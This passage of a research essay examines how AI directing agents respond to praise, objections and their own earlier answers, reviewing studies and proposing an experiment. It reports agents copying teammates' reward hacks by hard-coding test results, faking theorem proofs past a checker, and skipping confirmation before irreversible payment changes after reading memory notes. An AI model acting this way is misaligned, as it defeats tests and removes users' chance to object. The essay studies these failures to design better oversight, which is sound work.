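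Some evidence also suggests that people don't simply stop paying attention as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

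Users don't always interrupt an agent to object. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent, while 17% occurred because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Silence is some evidence that the work is going well if experienced users are watching, but not if the user left the agent running overnight. The agent's context can look exactly the same in both cases.

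## How models weigh agreement and objection in their context

Language models can give far too much weight to objections they receive, while giving about the right weight to agreement. People with power tend to give objections too little weight. But models also become more confident in an answer when they can see that they have already given it, and by evening the directing agent in the billing project has a whole day of its own statements in its context.

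### A second opinion on latitude

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models about the latitudes of cities, with two options for each. After the model had answered, a second prompt told it that another language model, trained on the same data, had also answered the question. The prompt gave that advisor's accuracy and its answer, and asked for a final choice. The advisor didn't exist, so the researchers could set three things independently:

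- whether the model could see its own first answer or found "xx" in its place
- whether the advice agreed with that answer, opposed it or was blank
- how accurate the advisor supposedly was, from 50% to 100% in steps of ten

This makes 36 combinations, and the main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 questions under each. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options and rescaled it to match how often the model was right. They couldn't have run the hidden condition on people, because people remember what they have just said.

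Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%.

Suppose a model is 70% confident in option b, and an advisor with 60% accuracy chooses a. The likelihood ratio for b is 0.4/0.6, so by Bayes' rule the model's confidence in b should fall to 61%. If the advisor had chosen b, it should have risen to 78%. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes after opposing advice, but only 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. In this example, those ratios would lower its confidence to about 46%, which is enough to change its answer, or raise it to about 79%.

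The overreaction also shows in the cases where Gemma switched its answer. With two options, switching makes sense only if the advisor is more likely to be right than you are.

| Advisor's stated accuracy | Should switch if less confident than | Usually switched if less confident than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the advice was only 50% accurate, which the prompt described as chance. Gemma still usually gave up its answer unless its confidence was at least 77%.

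Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may have made models too deferential. That can't be the whole explanation, because the base models that Kumarappan and Mujoo tested gave in readily without that training. Ordinary sycophancy also fits the results poorly, because it should make a model overvalue agreement as well as opposition.

### When the first answer stays in view

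A working agent can usually see what it said earlier, so the condition with a visible answer is more realistic, and the result there looks quite different. The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian figure, in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | +5 | +9 |
| Blank | 0 | +21 |
| Opposed | −30 | +9 |

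Seeing its own answer made Gemma 21 points too confident, although the answer gave it no new information. It also overreacted to opposing advice, by a factor of about two after the researchers accounted for this boost. The boost outweighed the overreaction, so Gemma favored its first answer slightly too much overall.

Kumaran and colleagues think a model may treat its earlier answer as a stand-in for the evidence behind it. It would then be counting the same evidence twice, like someone who takes a second report from the same dashboard as independent support. In an easier task, when the researchers replaced the model's answer with a wrong one, it corrected the answer in about three-quarters of cases, so it wasn't just copying.

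Gemma was usually more than 90% confident in the visible answers already, so agreement could raise its confidence only slightly. The results therefore can't show whether agreement hardens a view that a model has already stated, which is the directing agent's situation.

Other researchers have since found the same attachment in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers, either in the model's own message or in the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the measure of confidence. The effect varied a lot. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 11 points on one measure and less than 3 on the other two.

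In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels on two messages in a debate, so that another agent's response appeared as the model's own. In three small models, the swap multiplied the odds of choosing that response's answer over the alternative by 2.1 to 3.7. Moving a message elsewhere in the prompt changed the odds by at most about 3%.

The evidence is less clear on whether the answer has to be the model's own. When Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible first answer came from a different model, the attachment disappeared. But in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) found that a correct worked solution protected Qwen3.5-27B from bad advice whether it appeared as the model's own work or another participant's. A full solution may persuade through reasoning that a bare letter lacks. That doesn't explain the label-swapping result,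 where the messages also contained reasoning, so the models themselves may differ.

Models also correct fewer of their mistakes when they can see their earlier answers. In Ni's experiment, a short note giving the right answer corrected 80% of Qwen's wrong first answers when the model couldn't see them, but only 23% when it could see its earlier reasoning and answer.

Telling a model to ignore its earlier answers may not make it more accurate. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) tested models that answered questions about videos as clues arrived over several turns. The instruction did not improve accuracy in the one model that received it (58.0% before, 54.7% after). Deleting their earlier answers from the context helped three models about as much as having a user point out that those answers were wrong.

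In the billing project, the directing agent would have to weigh a late warning about refunds against everything it has already written about the software being nearly ready. Compaction could make the agent more or less stubborn. If the summary kept its earlier conclusions but dropped the reasons, the agent might find those conclusions harder to question. If the summary dropped the conclusions, the agent might abandon a good plan too readily.

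### The contrast with people

The experiments on advice suggest that people with power tend to discount dissent. Ordinary people also respond more to agreement than to disagreement. *What's the Difference?* (2026) studied people who used an AI voice assistant to diagnose symptoms. Agreement from the assistant raised their confidence by 0.96 points on the study's scale, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. The 0.09 is an average of increases and decreases, and many people changed their diagnosis after the assistant contradicted them, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

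Gemma's asymmetry ran the other way. If a directing agent responds like Gemma, the risk that dissent never reaches it is greater than the risk that it ignores dissent. A single clear message about refunds might stop the move to the new software. If so, better reporting would help more than trying to make the agent humbler.

That conclusion needs some caution, because nobody told Gemma it was in charge, and its advisor was a stranger with a stated accuracy, not a subordinate. A senior title also made the small model in Barkett's experiment less likely to change its position. A directing agent might therefore discount objections more than Gemma did, both because of its title and because it can see its earlier answers.

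Being easily swayed is also a weakness. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models find their way across a grid with the full map and all the rewards visible. Misleading advice still lowered the success rate by 19 points for Command A and 14 for GPT-4.1-mini, compared with no advice. An agent that easily swayed would take the refund warning seriously, but it might also abandon sound code because one subagent wrongly objected to it.

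### Whether newer models still overreact

The models in the original experiment are old. Besides two sizes of Gemma 3, the researchers tested GPT-4o, which showed both tendencies. They also tested o1-preview, which also stuck to answers it could see, though they couldn't read its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model ignored the advice. In a version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumaran and colleagues report both tendencies across a range of models, in factual and reasoning tasks. But nobody seems to have repeated the full two-turn design on the frontier models of late 2026.

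Not all models overreacted. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome, for how likely some evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen, and for a revised probability after seeing the evidence. They then compared each revision with the one implied by the model's own numbers. Some models revised too much and others too little. Models also tended to shift further towards a prediction when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed third party. This additional shift usually increased errors in models that already overreacted, but it could accidentally bring a model that underreacted closer to the right figure.

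More recent models also differ widely in how easily a false claim changes their answers. Ni cites a 2026 comparison by Kumar and Chopra in which a note from a "verified source" changed 45% of Qwen3.5-27B's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The comparison doesn't show whether Gemini would also resist a correct note.

Some recent models agree less when a user seeks agreement. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested 106 models on questions with a short tag at the end. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the user 32 points less often when the question ended in "right?" than when it was neutral, and 14 points more often when it ended in "maybe?". Almost every model agreed more when the tag was tentative than when it was confident. The wording may partly explain this, since "maybe" asks only whether something is possible. The test also measured whether models agree with users, not how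 they respond when users agree with them.

How much an objection counts also depends on where it appears and whether it comes with an argument. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it almost always got right, adding a note that named a wrong answer. A note with no argument caused the most errors when it came just before the model answered, with an error rate of 21.7%, compared with 10.9% when it was in the system message at the start. Adding a false argument reversed the pattern, with an error rate of 67.2% when the note came before the question and 40.4% when it came just before the answer. The prompts were short, so the pattern may not hold in a context that has filled up over a whole day.

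A source's record seems to matter more than its rank. In experiments by Batra and colleagues, describing another agent as having a strong track record instead of a poor one multiplied the odds that a model adopted its answer by 1.8 to 6.7. Describing it as a professor instead of an ordinary member of the public multiplied the odds by 1.0 to 2.2. An agent might therefore give more weight to a subagent with a good record of finding bugs than to one described as a "senior reviewer".

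An agent's explanation of why it accepted an objection may be unreliable. Batra and colleagues made models answer right after reading other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. When Qwen3.5-9B went on to change its answer, this forced answer already matched the final one 65% of the time, compared with 22% when it reconsidered alone. The model seems to have written much of its reasoning after it had decided.

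### Confidence that rises under opposition

Models debating each other can become more confident without any agreement, so the agreement around an agent may not be why it became overconfident.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 policy debates among ten models. Each model argued an assigned side and privately rated its chance of winning after each of three rounds. Only one side can win, so the ratings should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% at the start and 83.3% by the end. When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. It still rose, but only to 57.1%, when the researchers told them their chance was exactly 50%.

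These models received only opposing arguments, yet they became more confident. Each round also added another of the model's own speeches to its context, so a tendency to stick to what it has already said may partly explain the increase. The assigned role may also matter, because people who argue for a side usually sound confident and the model could be imitating them. The models' confidence was also about winning the debate, which is different from believing that their side was right.

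In the latitude experiment, by contrast, opposition sharply lowered the model's confidence. The model received a bare answer from a source of known accuracy and had only its chosen letter to defend, whereas a debater has to write a rebuttal. Like a debater, a directing agent that must reply to every concern by justifying its plan could end up more committed after an objection than before.

A model can also become more confident after giving in to an objection. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B received persuasive messages that questioned its first answers. Its confidence then became a worse guide to whether it was right, and many of the answers it became more confident in had changed from correct to incorrect.

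This makes the effect of praise harder to measure. Suppose a directing agent is 60% confident in the morning and 85% confident after a day of approvals. Some of that rise might have happened on a day of complaints, or on a day when nobody wrote. To isolate the effect of agreement, an experimenter would have to compare conversations of the same length, with about the same amount written by the agent.

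### What argument and reading do to stated views

Models' views can also shift over longer contexts. Geng and colleagues tested models' views before and after four activities. In debates, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds. In persuasion sessions, one model tried to persuade the other using a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. The other two activities were reading political texts of up to 80,000 words and doing web research.

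The researchers also gave models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a view. For example, a model might say it supports veganism and then have to pick a restaurant. The table shows how often two models changed their stated view and their choice of tool.

| Activity | GPT-5, stated view | GPT-5, tool choice | Claude Sonnet 4, stated view | Claude Sonnet 4, tool choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
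| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

The debate and persuasion figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions. Half of the debate and persuasion questions were moral dilemmas, and half were risky requests that one model in the pair would answer and the other would refuse. The reading and research figures come from political survey questions, so some of the difference between the activities may be due to the questions.

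The effect extended to the tools the models chose as well as what they said. In persuasion sessions, stated views shifted mostly in the early rounds, while tool choices kept changing as the conversation got longer.

None of this tested deference, since nobody praised the model, obeyed it or hid an objection from it. Debate and persuasion exposed it to active disagreement, and GPT-5's large shifts there are further evidence that disagreement can change a model substantially.

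The reading task comes closer to filtered feedback, because the material was one-sided and nobody was addressing the model. The model's stated views generally moved towards the politics of what it had read. Grok 4 moved most, changing 27.2% of its positions. Hiding the sentences most relevant to each question didn't consistently reduce the shift. Grok 4 still changed its view on 90% of a smaller set of questions after reading conservative texts with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. So the general slant of a text seems to matter as well as its particular facts. If subagents' reports work the same way, forty positive reports might make a directing agent more optimistic even about a subject none of them mentions, such as refunds.

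Shifts like these may be partly reversible. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examined a model's internal representations, which had moved far from where they started during a conversation about chakras. The researchers then added an exchange in which the user asked the model to review the conversation for anything problematic and the model criticized its own replies. This undid part of the shift, but it may have made the model less confident in general without making it better at telling which of its replies were wrong.

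### Agreement aimed at the model itself

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) is the closest test of how agreement affects a model. After a model answered a factual question, the user either said "Yes, that's correct" and asked for the answer again, asked again without comment, said the answer was wrong, or suggested a different one. Tran used mostly small open-weight models and measured confidence in four ways.

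Agreeing with a model, like asking it again, almost never led it to fix a mistake. Supplying the correct answer fixed at least four times as many mistakes. Tran also asked Qwen2.5-7B whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true", which barely changed after the user agreed. The model's stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user only asked again and the model's answers were no less accurate.

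An objection with no content, such as "I think that's wrong", did little good either. It made answers unstable without correcting wrong ones. But among 81 mistakes that Qwen had already repeated once, giving it the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. For the billing project, this suggests that "no test covers refunds" would be much more useful than "I have concerns about this plan".

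However, one "yes, that's correct" is very different from a day of approvals. The correction test used mistakes that models had repeated when asked the question again, not mistakes that had been praised, so it can't show whether agreement makes an error harder to correct. No published experiment seems to have varied how much praise or agreement a model receives over many turns, kept the other information the same, and measured how the model responds to a sound objection.

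Anyone running that experiment will need to measure confidence carefully. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to an answer, while the probabilities it gives its answers are a better guide to whether it is right. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the tone of a prompt can also raise stated confidence without a matching change in those probabilities. A directing agent that had spent the day reading cheerful messages might therefore report 95% confidence just because of their tone. A better test would be whether it delays the move after receiving the refund warning.

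## Whether agents' conduct drifts when nobody objects

Agents' conduct doesn't seem to get steadily worse the longer they run, but it can change sharply once their context shows a rule being broken without objection. Most of the evidence comes from agents that saw what other agents had done, and very little comes from agents that direct others and are surrounded by approval.

### How an unchallenged action becomes a precedent

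Suppose a subagent in the billing project can't get a currency test to pass, so it writes code that returns the exact number the test expects. The company's instructions forbid this, but the directing agent marks the task complete. The code and the approval stay in the directing agent's context. When another subagent has the same problem a few hours later, the directing agent already has an example of how this project handles failing tests.

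Language models are good at continuing patterns, including bad ones. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) identified this as the main reason agents strayed from their goals. In one test, the researchers swapped the histories of GPT-4o mini, which strayed most, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o mini did somewhat better when it continued Claude's work, and Claude did slightly worse when it continued GPT-4o mini's. Most of these differences could have been due to chance.

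Newer models resist pressure better but can still pick up another agent's drift. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximize a fictional fund's profits while a stream of messages urged them to favor low-emission companies. All the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had them take over from GPT-4o mini after it had strayed from the goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further the same way, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

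Earlier harmful actions are often not enough on their own to make a model choose another. Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, gave 17 models 100 short scenarios in which three harmful actions had already taken place, and asked them to choose the next one. With reasoning switched off, six models never chose a harmful action, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 48% of scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76%. But when the instructions also told the model to stay consistent with the earlier strategy, four of those six chose a harmful action 91% to 98% of the time. The same instruction did little harm when the earlier actions were safe. An agent told to follow a project's existing conventions could be in a similar position.

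### Copying a teammate's cheat

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether one agent's cheating spreads to others. Vaid ran 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task as specified. An agent cheated if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

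Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code. The system labeled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also planted cheats in the record to check that the example itself caused the change. With one accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 58% of the time instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

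Rejecting cheats only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all labeled "rejected", and 59 of the 172 (34%) cheated anyway. This suggests that seeing a cheat may influence agents more than whether it was approved.

Approval also matters a great deal, however. The table combines results from three of Vaid's experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna.

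| What the agent saw | No cheat in view | A teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about acceptance | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 cheated (64%) |
| Information about acceptance | 30 of 68 cheated (44%) | 81 of 84 cheated (96%) |

Agents in the bottom left cell read one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Those in the bottom right also saw the label "accepted" on the cheat. Seeing a cheat raised the rate by 52 to 58 percentage points, and information about acceptance raised it by 32 to 38. Seeing a cheat seems to matter more, but the comparison is rough because the experiments differed in other ways.

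An agent might copy a cheat for at least two reasons. The cheat may look permitted, or it may show the agent how to pass a test that correct code can't pass. Vaid found support for both. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their reasoning, and adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents therefore still copied a cheat that was now recorded as a violation.

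The experiments that best match silence are those in which nobody judged the work. Vaid built networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see the unlabeled code of six neighbors. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings instead of staying silent, cheating reached only 12%. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, where none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

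Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Praise for the cheat had no visible effect. When the cheater endorsed its own method in the chat, 53 of 84 agents cheated, compared with 54 of 84 when nobody commented. An honest warning cut the number to 18, so in this setting the lack of an objection did more harm than praise did.

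Something similar has happened without a planted cheater. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that had to prove mathematical theorems. One discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven claim became trivially true. The automatic checker accepted the result, and the platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs.

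None of this shows that deference makes a directing agent break rules, because Vaid's agents were peers and the main change in their context was an example of cheating. But the results suggest that one unchallenged bad decision could have a large effect on a directing agent's later conduct. Explicit permission from above also has a strong effect. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), models largely stopped complying with a rule when a manager authorized the violation or a company policy put cost first. The manager's hourly approvals in the billing project are vaguer, so they may have less effect.

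### The AI manager of a small shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is a rare example of one agent managing another in a real business. An agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, selling snacks and other items to staff. It had been giving too many discounts, so in the second phase Anthropic added a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it.

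Claudius often asked Cash to approve lenient treatment for customers. Cash refused more than 100 of these requests but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which cost the shop the item's full price. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite its manager.

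The two agents also praised each other at length, an extreme form of deferential feedback that came as much from the manager as from the employee. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had been talking all night about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, Cash celebrated almost 13 hours of supposed achievements, and Claudius replied that its manager had delivered "the ultimate final recognition".

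The case doesn't show that praise made Cash lenient. Anthropic doesn't report whether Cash's approval rate rose over time, so Cash may have been lenient from the start rather than drifting. Some of the requests may also have been reasonable. Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so they shared many weaknesses. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful caused many of the problems. Better instructions later fixed some of them, including the all-night conversations.

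Cash did respond to a clear objection. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, and Cash called the idea "brilliant". Cash canceled the plan after an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts in the United States, a problem neither agent had raised. This fits the evidence that models often give objections plenty of weight.

### Whether drift keeps growing

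If each unchallenged mistake made the next one more likely, an agent's conduct would get worse throughout a long run. *Drift No More?* found that divergence from a reference model instead settled around a fairly constant level. It describes the process with this equation:

D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here D_t is the divergence at turn t, g_t is a systematic push that depends on how far the model has already diverged, η_t is random variation, and δ_t is the effect of a correction, such as a reminder of the goal. If g_t becomes negative when divergence is high, the model tends to move back, and divergence stays near some level D*.

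To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + bD_t, so D* = −a/b

For Llama 3.1 8B in a rewriting task, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, so D* was 20.4. With reminders, D* fell to 17.6 for this model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger Llama model. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered the average divergence of three models by 6% to 12%.

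The equation makes the evidence for a pull back towards D* look stronger than it is. If divergence varied at random around a constant average, a lower value would tend to follow an unusually high one, and b would be about −1. Three of the six reported values of b are within 0.05 of −1. The absence of an upward trend is more informative, but the conversations lasted only eight to ten turns. The models were also playing customers or rewriting a passage under conflicting instructions, and nobody deferred to them.

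*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) studied much longer runs, in which three copies of a model talked without a set task for up to 1,000 rounds. The agents kept using new words, but the range of meanings they expressed narrowed, and they stayed fairly close to where they had started. The models' weights were fixed throughout, so the narrowing came from the accumulating text.

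Kong and colleagues tested whether sycophancy explains why agents' conversations converge, since agents that always agree might end up repeating one another. They altered the internal activity of Llama 3 8B in a way that cut its sycophancy by 58%, but the conversations converged as before. A single model that read only its own output also settled into a narrow range, even though it had no other agent to agree with.

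Kong and colleagues suggest that models converge because they reuse their own earlier text. They found components in Llama 3 8B that look up what followed a similar passage earlier in the conversation and make the model more likely to write it again. If they are right, an agent could become repetitive over a long run whether or not anyone agreed with it.

This doesn't rule out an effect of deference on conduct. Kong and colleagues measured how much the meaning of the agents' writing varied, and an agent can keep writing the same kind of thing without breaking any rules. They tried reducing sycophancy in only one small model, with three runs, so they could have missed a modest effect. Their agents also received almost no outside information, whereas a directing agent continually gets new results.

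*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift accelerates, with agents declining faster after several hundred interactions, but every figure comes from simulated workflows and projections. These figures show what would happen under the paper's assumptions and provide no evidence about real agents.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

An agent can start a new session with the same weights it had before the last one, whereas a chief executive who has been flattered for ten years can't start again. Vaid's results show how much this can help. Among agents that went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%.

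Agents also don't seem to seek status. Powerful people may resist experts to protect their rank, but a directing agent gains nothing from keeping its position, so if it ignores a good subagent, that is probably not the reason.

An agent also has no lasting opinion of itself for flattery to inflate. It can become attached to an answer it has already given, but that attachment depends on text in its context. Even then, its own past conduct may not influence it more than another agent's would. Vaid showed agents the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as their own earlier attempt. All 84 copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 repeated it when it was presented as their own.

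These differences matter less if agents run for a long time and keep notes. Cursor's coding agents worked for close to a week, and an agent that runs without restarting doesn't get the benefit of a fresh start. Stored notes can also carry a change in conduct from one session to the next, and this effect can be much stronger than Vaid found.

In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent then finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. One agent wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". The user had said this about a minor chore, but the agent recorded it as a general rule.

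The researchers then gave these notes to agents in new sessions with much higher stakes, such as changing where a company sends its payments. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 took an irreversible action without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the kind of task. A transcript of the original chore usually had a smaller effect than the notes, so much of the notes' effect seems to come from how agents summarize what they have learned.

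An agent that stops asking for permission also takes away the user's chance to object, so one lost objection can lead to many more. This is close to what people fear from unchecked power. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with rules about tests. After ten sessions in which agents had correctly updated outdated tests, notes from those sessions raised Claude Opus 4.8's rate of cheating on other programming problems from 29% to 74%, but Claude Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

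These scenarios were simulations designed to reveal the problem, and nearly all the models came from one company. More importantly, the agents were applying a reasonable instruction too widely, not acting out of pride or entitlement. An agent could therefore come to behave like an executive who no longer consults anyone, but for a quite different reason.

Another reply is that models have learned from human writing how powerful people behave, and may imitate them without wanting power. There is some evidence of this in how models talk. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* found that four of six models used "we" more and "I" less when they played the higher-status role, as human leaders do. For GPT-4.1, words such as "we" and "our" made up 3.7% of what the higher-status speaker said and 2.9% of what the lower-status speaker said. This evidence is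 the weakest part of the reply, because it only shows models copying leaders' pronouns, which is very different from copying their abuses of power.

### A direct test

To find out whether deference changes an agent's conduct, researchers would need to vary the feedback and the agent's role separately. They could give the same software tasks to six groups of agents, one for each combination of three kinds of feedback and two roles. Every agent would read the same number of reports and have a context of the same length. The reports would contain the same accurate results and differ only in the added comments.

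| Feedback | Comment added to each report |
|---|---|
| Deferential | Praise for the agent's plan and agreement with its latest decision |
| Frank | An accurate criticism of one of its decisions |
| Neutral | A description of similar length of which files changed |

Half the agents in each feedback group would assign the work and have the power to reject it. The other half would be peers who received the same reports but couldn't give orders to the colleagues who wrote them. The instructions should avoid titles such as "senior expert", because Barkett found that a title alone can make a model less likely to change its position.

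Researchers should script the comments, because live subagents might defer more to a directing agent than to a peer, and then the feedback would differ between roles. A later experiment could use live subagents to test whether the deference appears by itself.

The frank comments shouldn't mention the problem used in the final test, or the agents that receive them would know more than the others. Even then, an agent that has heard several accurate criticisms has good reason to be less confident in its decisions, so comparing deferential with neutral feedback is easier to interpret than comparing either with frank feedback. To study filtering as well, researchers could add groups whose reports leave out a few true warnings.

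They would then measure three things:

- **Confidence.** Before and after the reports, the researchers would ask whether the software is ready and record the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", which are a better guide than the confidence it states. They should ask in a copy of the session so that the question doesn't affect the rest of the work.
- **Response to a valid objection.** Near the end, some agents would receive a true warning that no test covers refunds, while others would receive an equally specific but false warning about another feature. An agent that delays the launch only after the true warning has weighed the objection well. One that delays after both may just be easily swayed.
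- **Rule-breaking.** The agent would face a faulty test, like those in Vaid's experiments, that it could pass only by cheating. People or models who don't know which group an agent belonged to should check the suspicious code, because only 78% of the cases flagged by Vaid's first automatic detector were really cheating.

No report should contain an example of cheating, because Vaid's results suggest that a single example could push the cheating rate in some models close to 100%, which would hide any effect of praise. The researchers should also test several models separately, since an average could hide the difference between a model that copies nearly every cheat and one that never does.

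Most of Vaid's experiments had 84 agents in each group. By a rough calculation, groups of that size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 7% to 22%, but often miss a smaller one. Testing whether feedback affects directing agents more than peers would take about twice as many agents per group, even if that difference were just as large.

If deferential feedback increased cheating in both roles, the feedback alone would be enough to change conduct. If it increased cheating only among directing agents, power would be making them more susceptible to the feedback. If directing agents cheated more than peers whatever comments they received, the role itself would be the likelier cause.

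Finally, the researchers could give each agent's notes to a fresh agent and repeat the measurements. If the fresh agent behaved normally without the notes but worse with them, starting a new session with the same notes wouldn't undo the effect.

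## Designing an agent's inputs so that dissent reaches it

Developers can change what a directing agent reads without retraining the model behind it. They can bring in reviewers who haven't seen the agent's opinion, ask other agents to criticize the plan, and keep objections from disappearing between one message and the next. These measures take time and money, and an agent that hears more criticism may also act on more bad criticism.

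### Reviewers who haven't seen the answer

*Independent dissent* is an objection that someone forms without seeing the view it disagrees with. A reviewer that shared the directing agent's context would read a day's worth of good news before looking at any code. With a fresh context, it can start from the requirements and the software, without seeing any sign of the expected answer.

Ma and colleagues used this approach to repair their simulated payment outage, in which reviewers often blamed an outside vendor because a vice-president had. In the repaired version, the agent writing the official report can't record a cause until a separate checker approves it. The writer submits a proposed cause with supporting records, and the software rejects records that are out of date or belong to another incident. The checker never sees the vice-president's claim. It examines whether the cause came before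 the failure, how it could have produced the failure, what happened when someone reversed it, and whether the records rule out other causes. Each approval covers only one entry.

In 20 new runs, no report blamed the vendor, and the agent completed all 20 reports. That is encouraging, but a true error rate of up to about 16% could produce the same result. All the runs used GPT-5.6 Sol, which wasn't among the ten models in the original experiment. Two other recent OpenAI models in that experiment never blamed the vendor when the vice-president did, even without the checker, so GPT-5.6 Sol might not have needed it either. An earlier version of the repair blocked reports that had good evidence.

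A fresh reviewer needs access to the evidence too. In another of the EAIR simulations, a contract broke a company rule about where data could be stored, and only the legal reviewer could read the rule. The legal reviewer caught the problem in 84.1% of its reviews, compared with 35.4% for a generalist. But the agent assigning the reviews gave 57.1% to the generalist and 37.9% to the legal reviewer. In the billing project, a reviewer that reads only the forty reports will probably miss the refund problem for the same reason the directing agent does. The reviewer needs a working copy of the software and permission to issue a refund.

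### Whether reviewers should confer

Several reviewers can either discuss their findings or work separately. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared these approaches using teams of ten copies of the same small model. Each agent answered a hard question, then revised its answer in two further rounds. In the debate version, it read the other nine agents' answers and reasoning before each revision. In the self-correction version, it saw only its own previous answer. In both versions, the most common final answer became the team's answer.

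| Model and test in Bertalanič and Fortuna | One agent, one attempt | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B, mathematics | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
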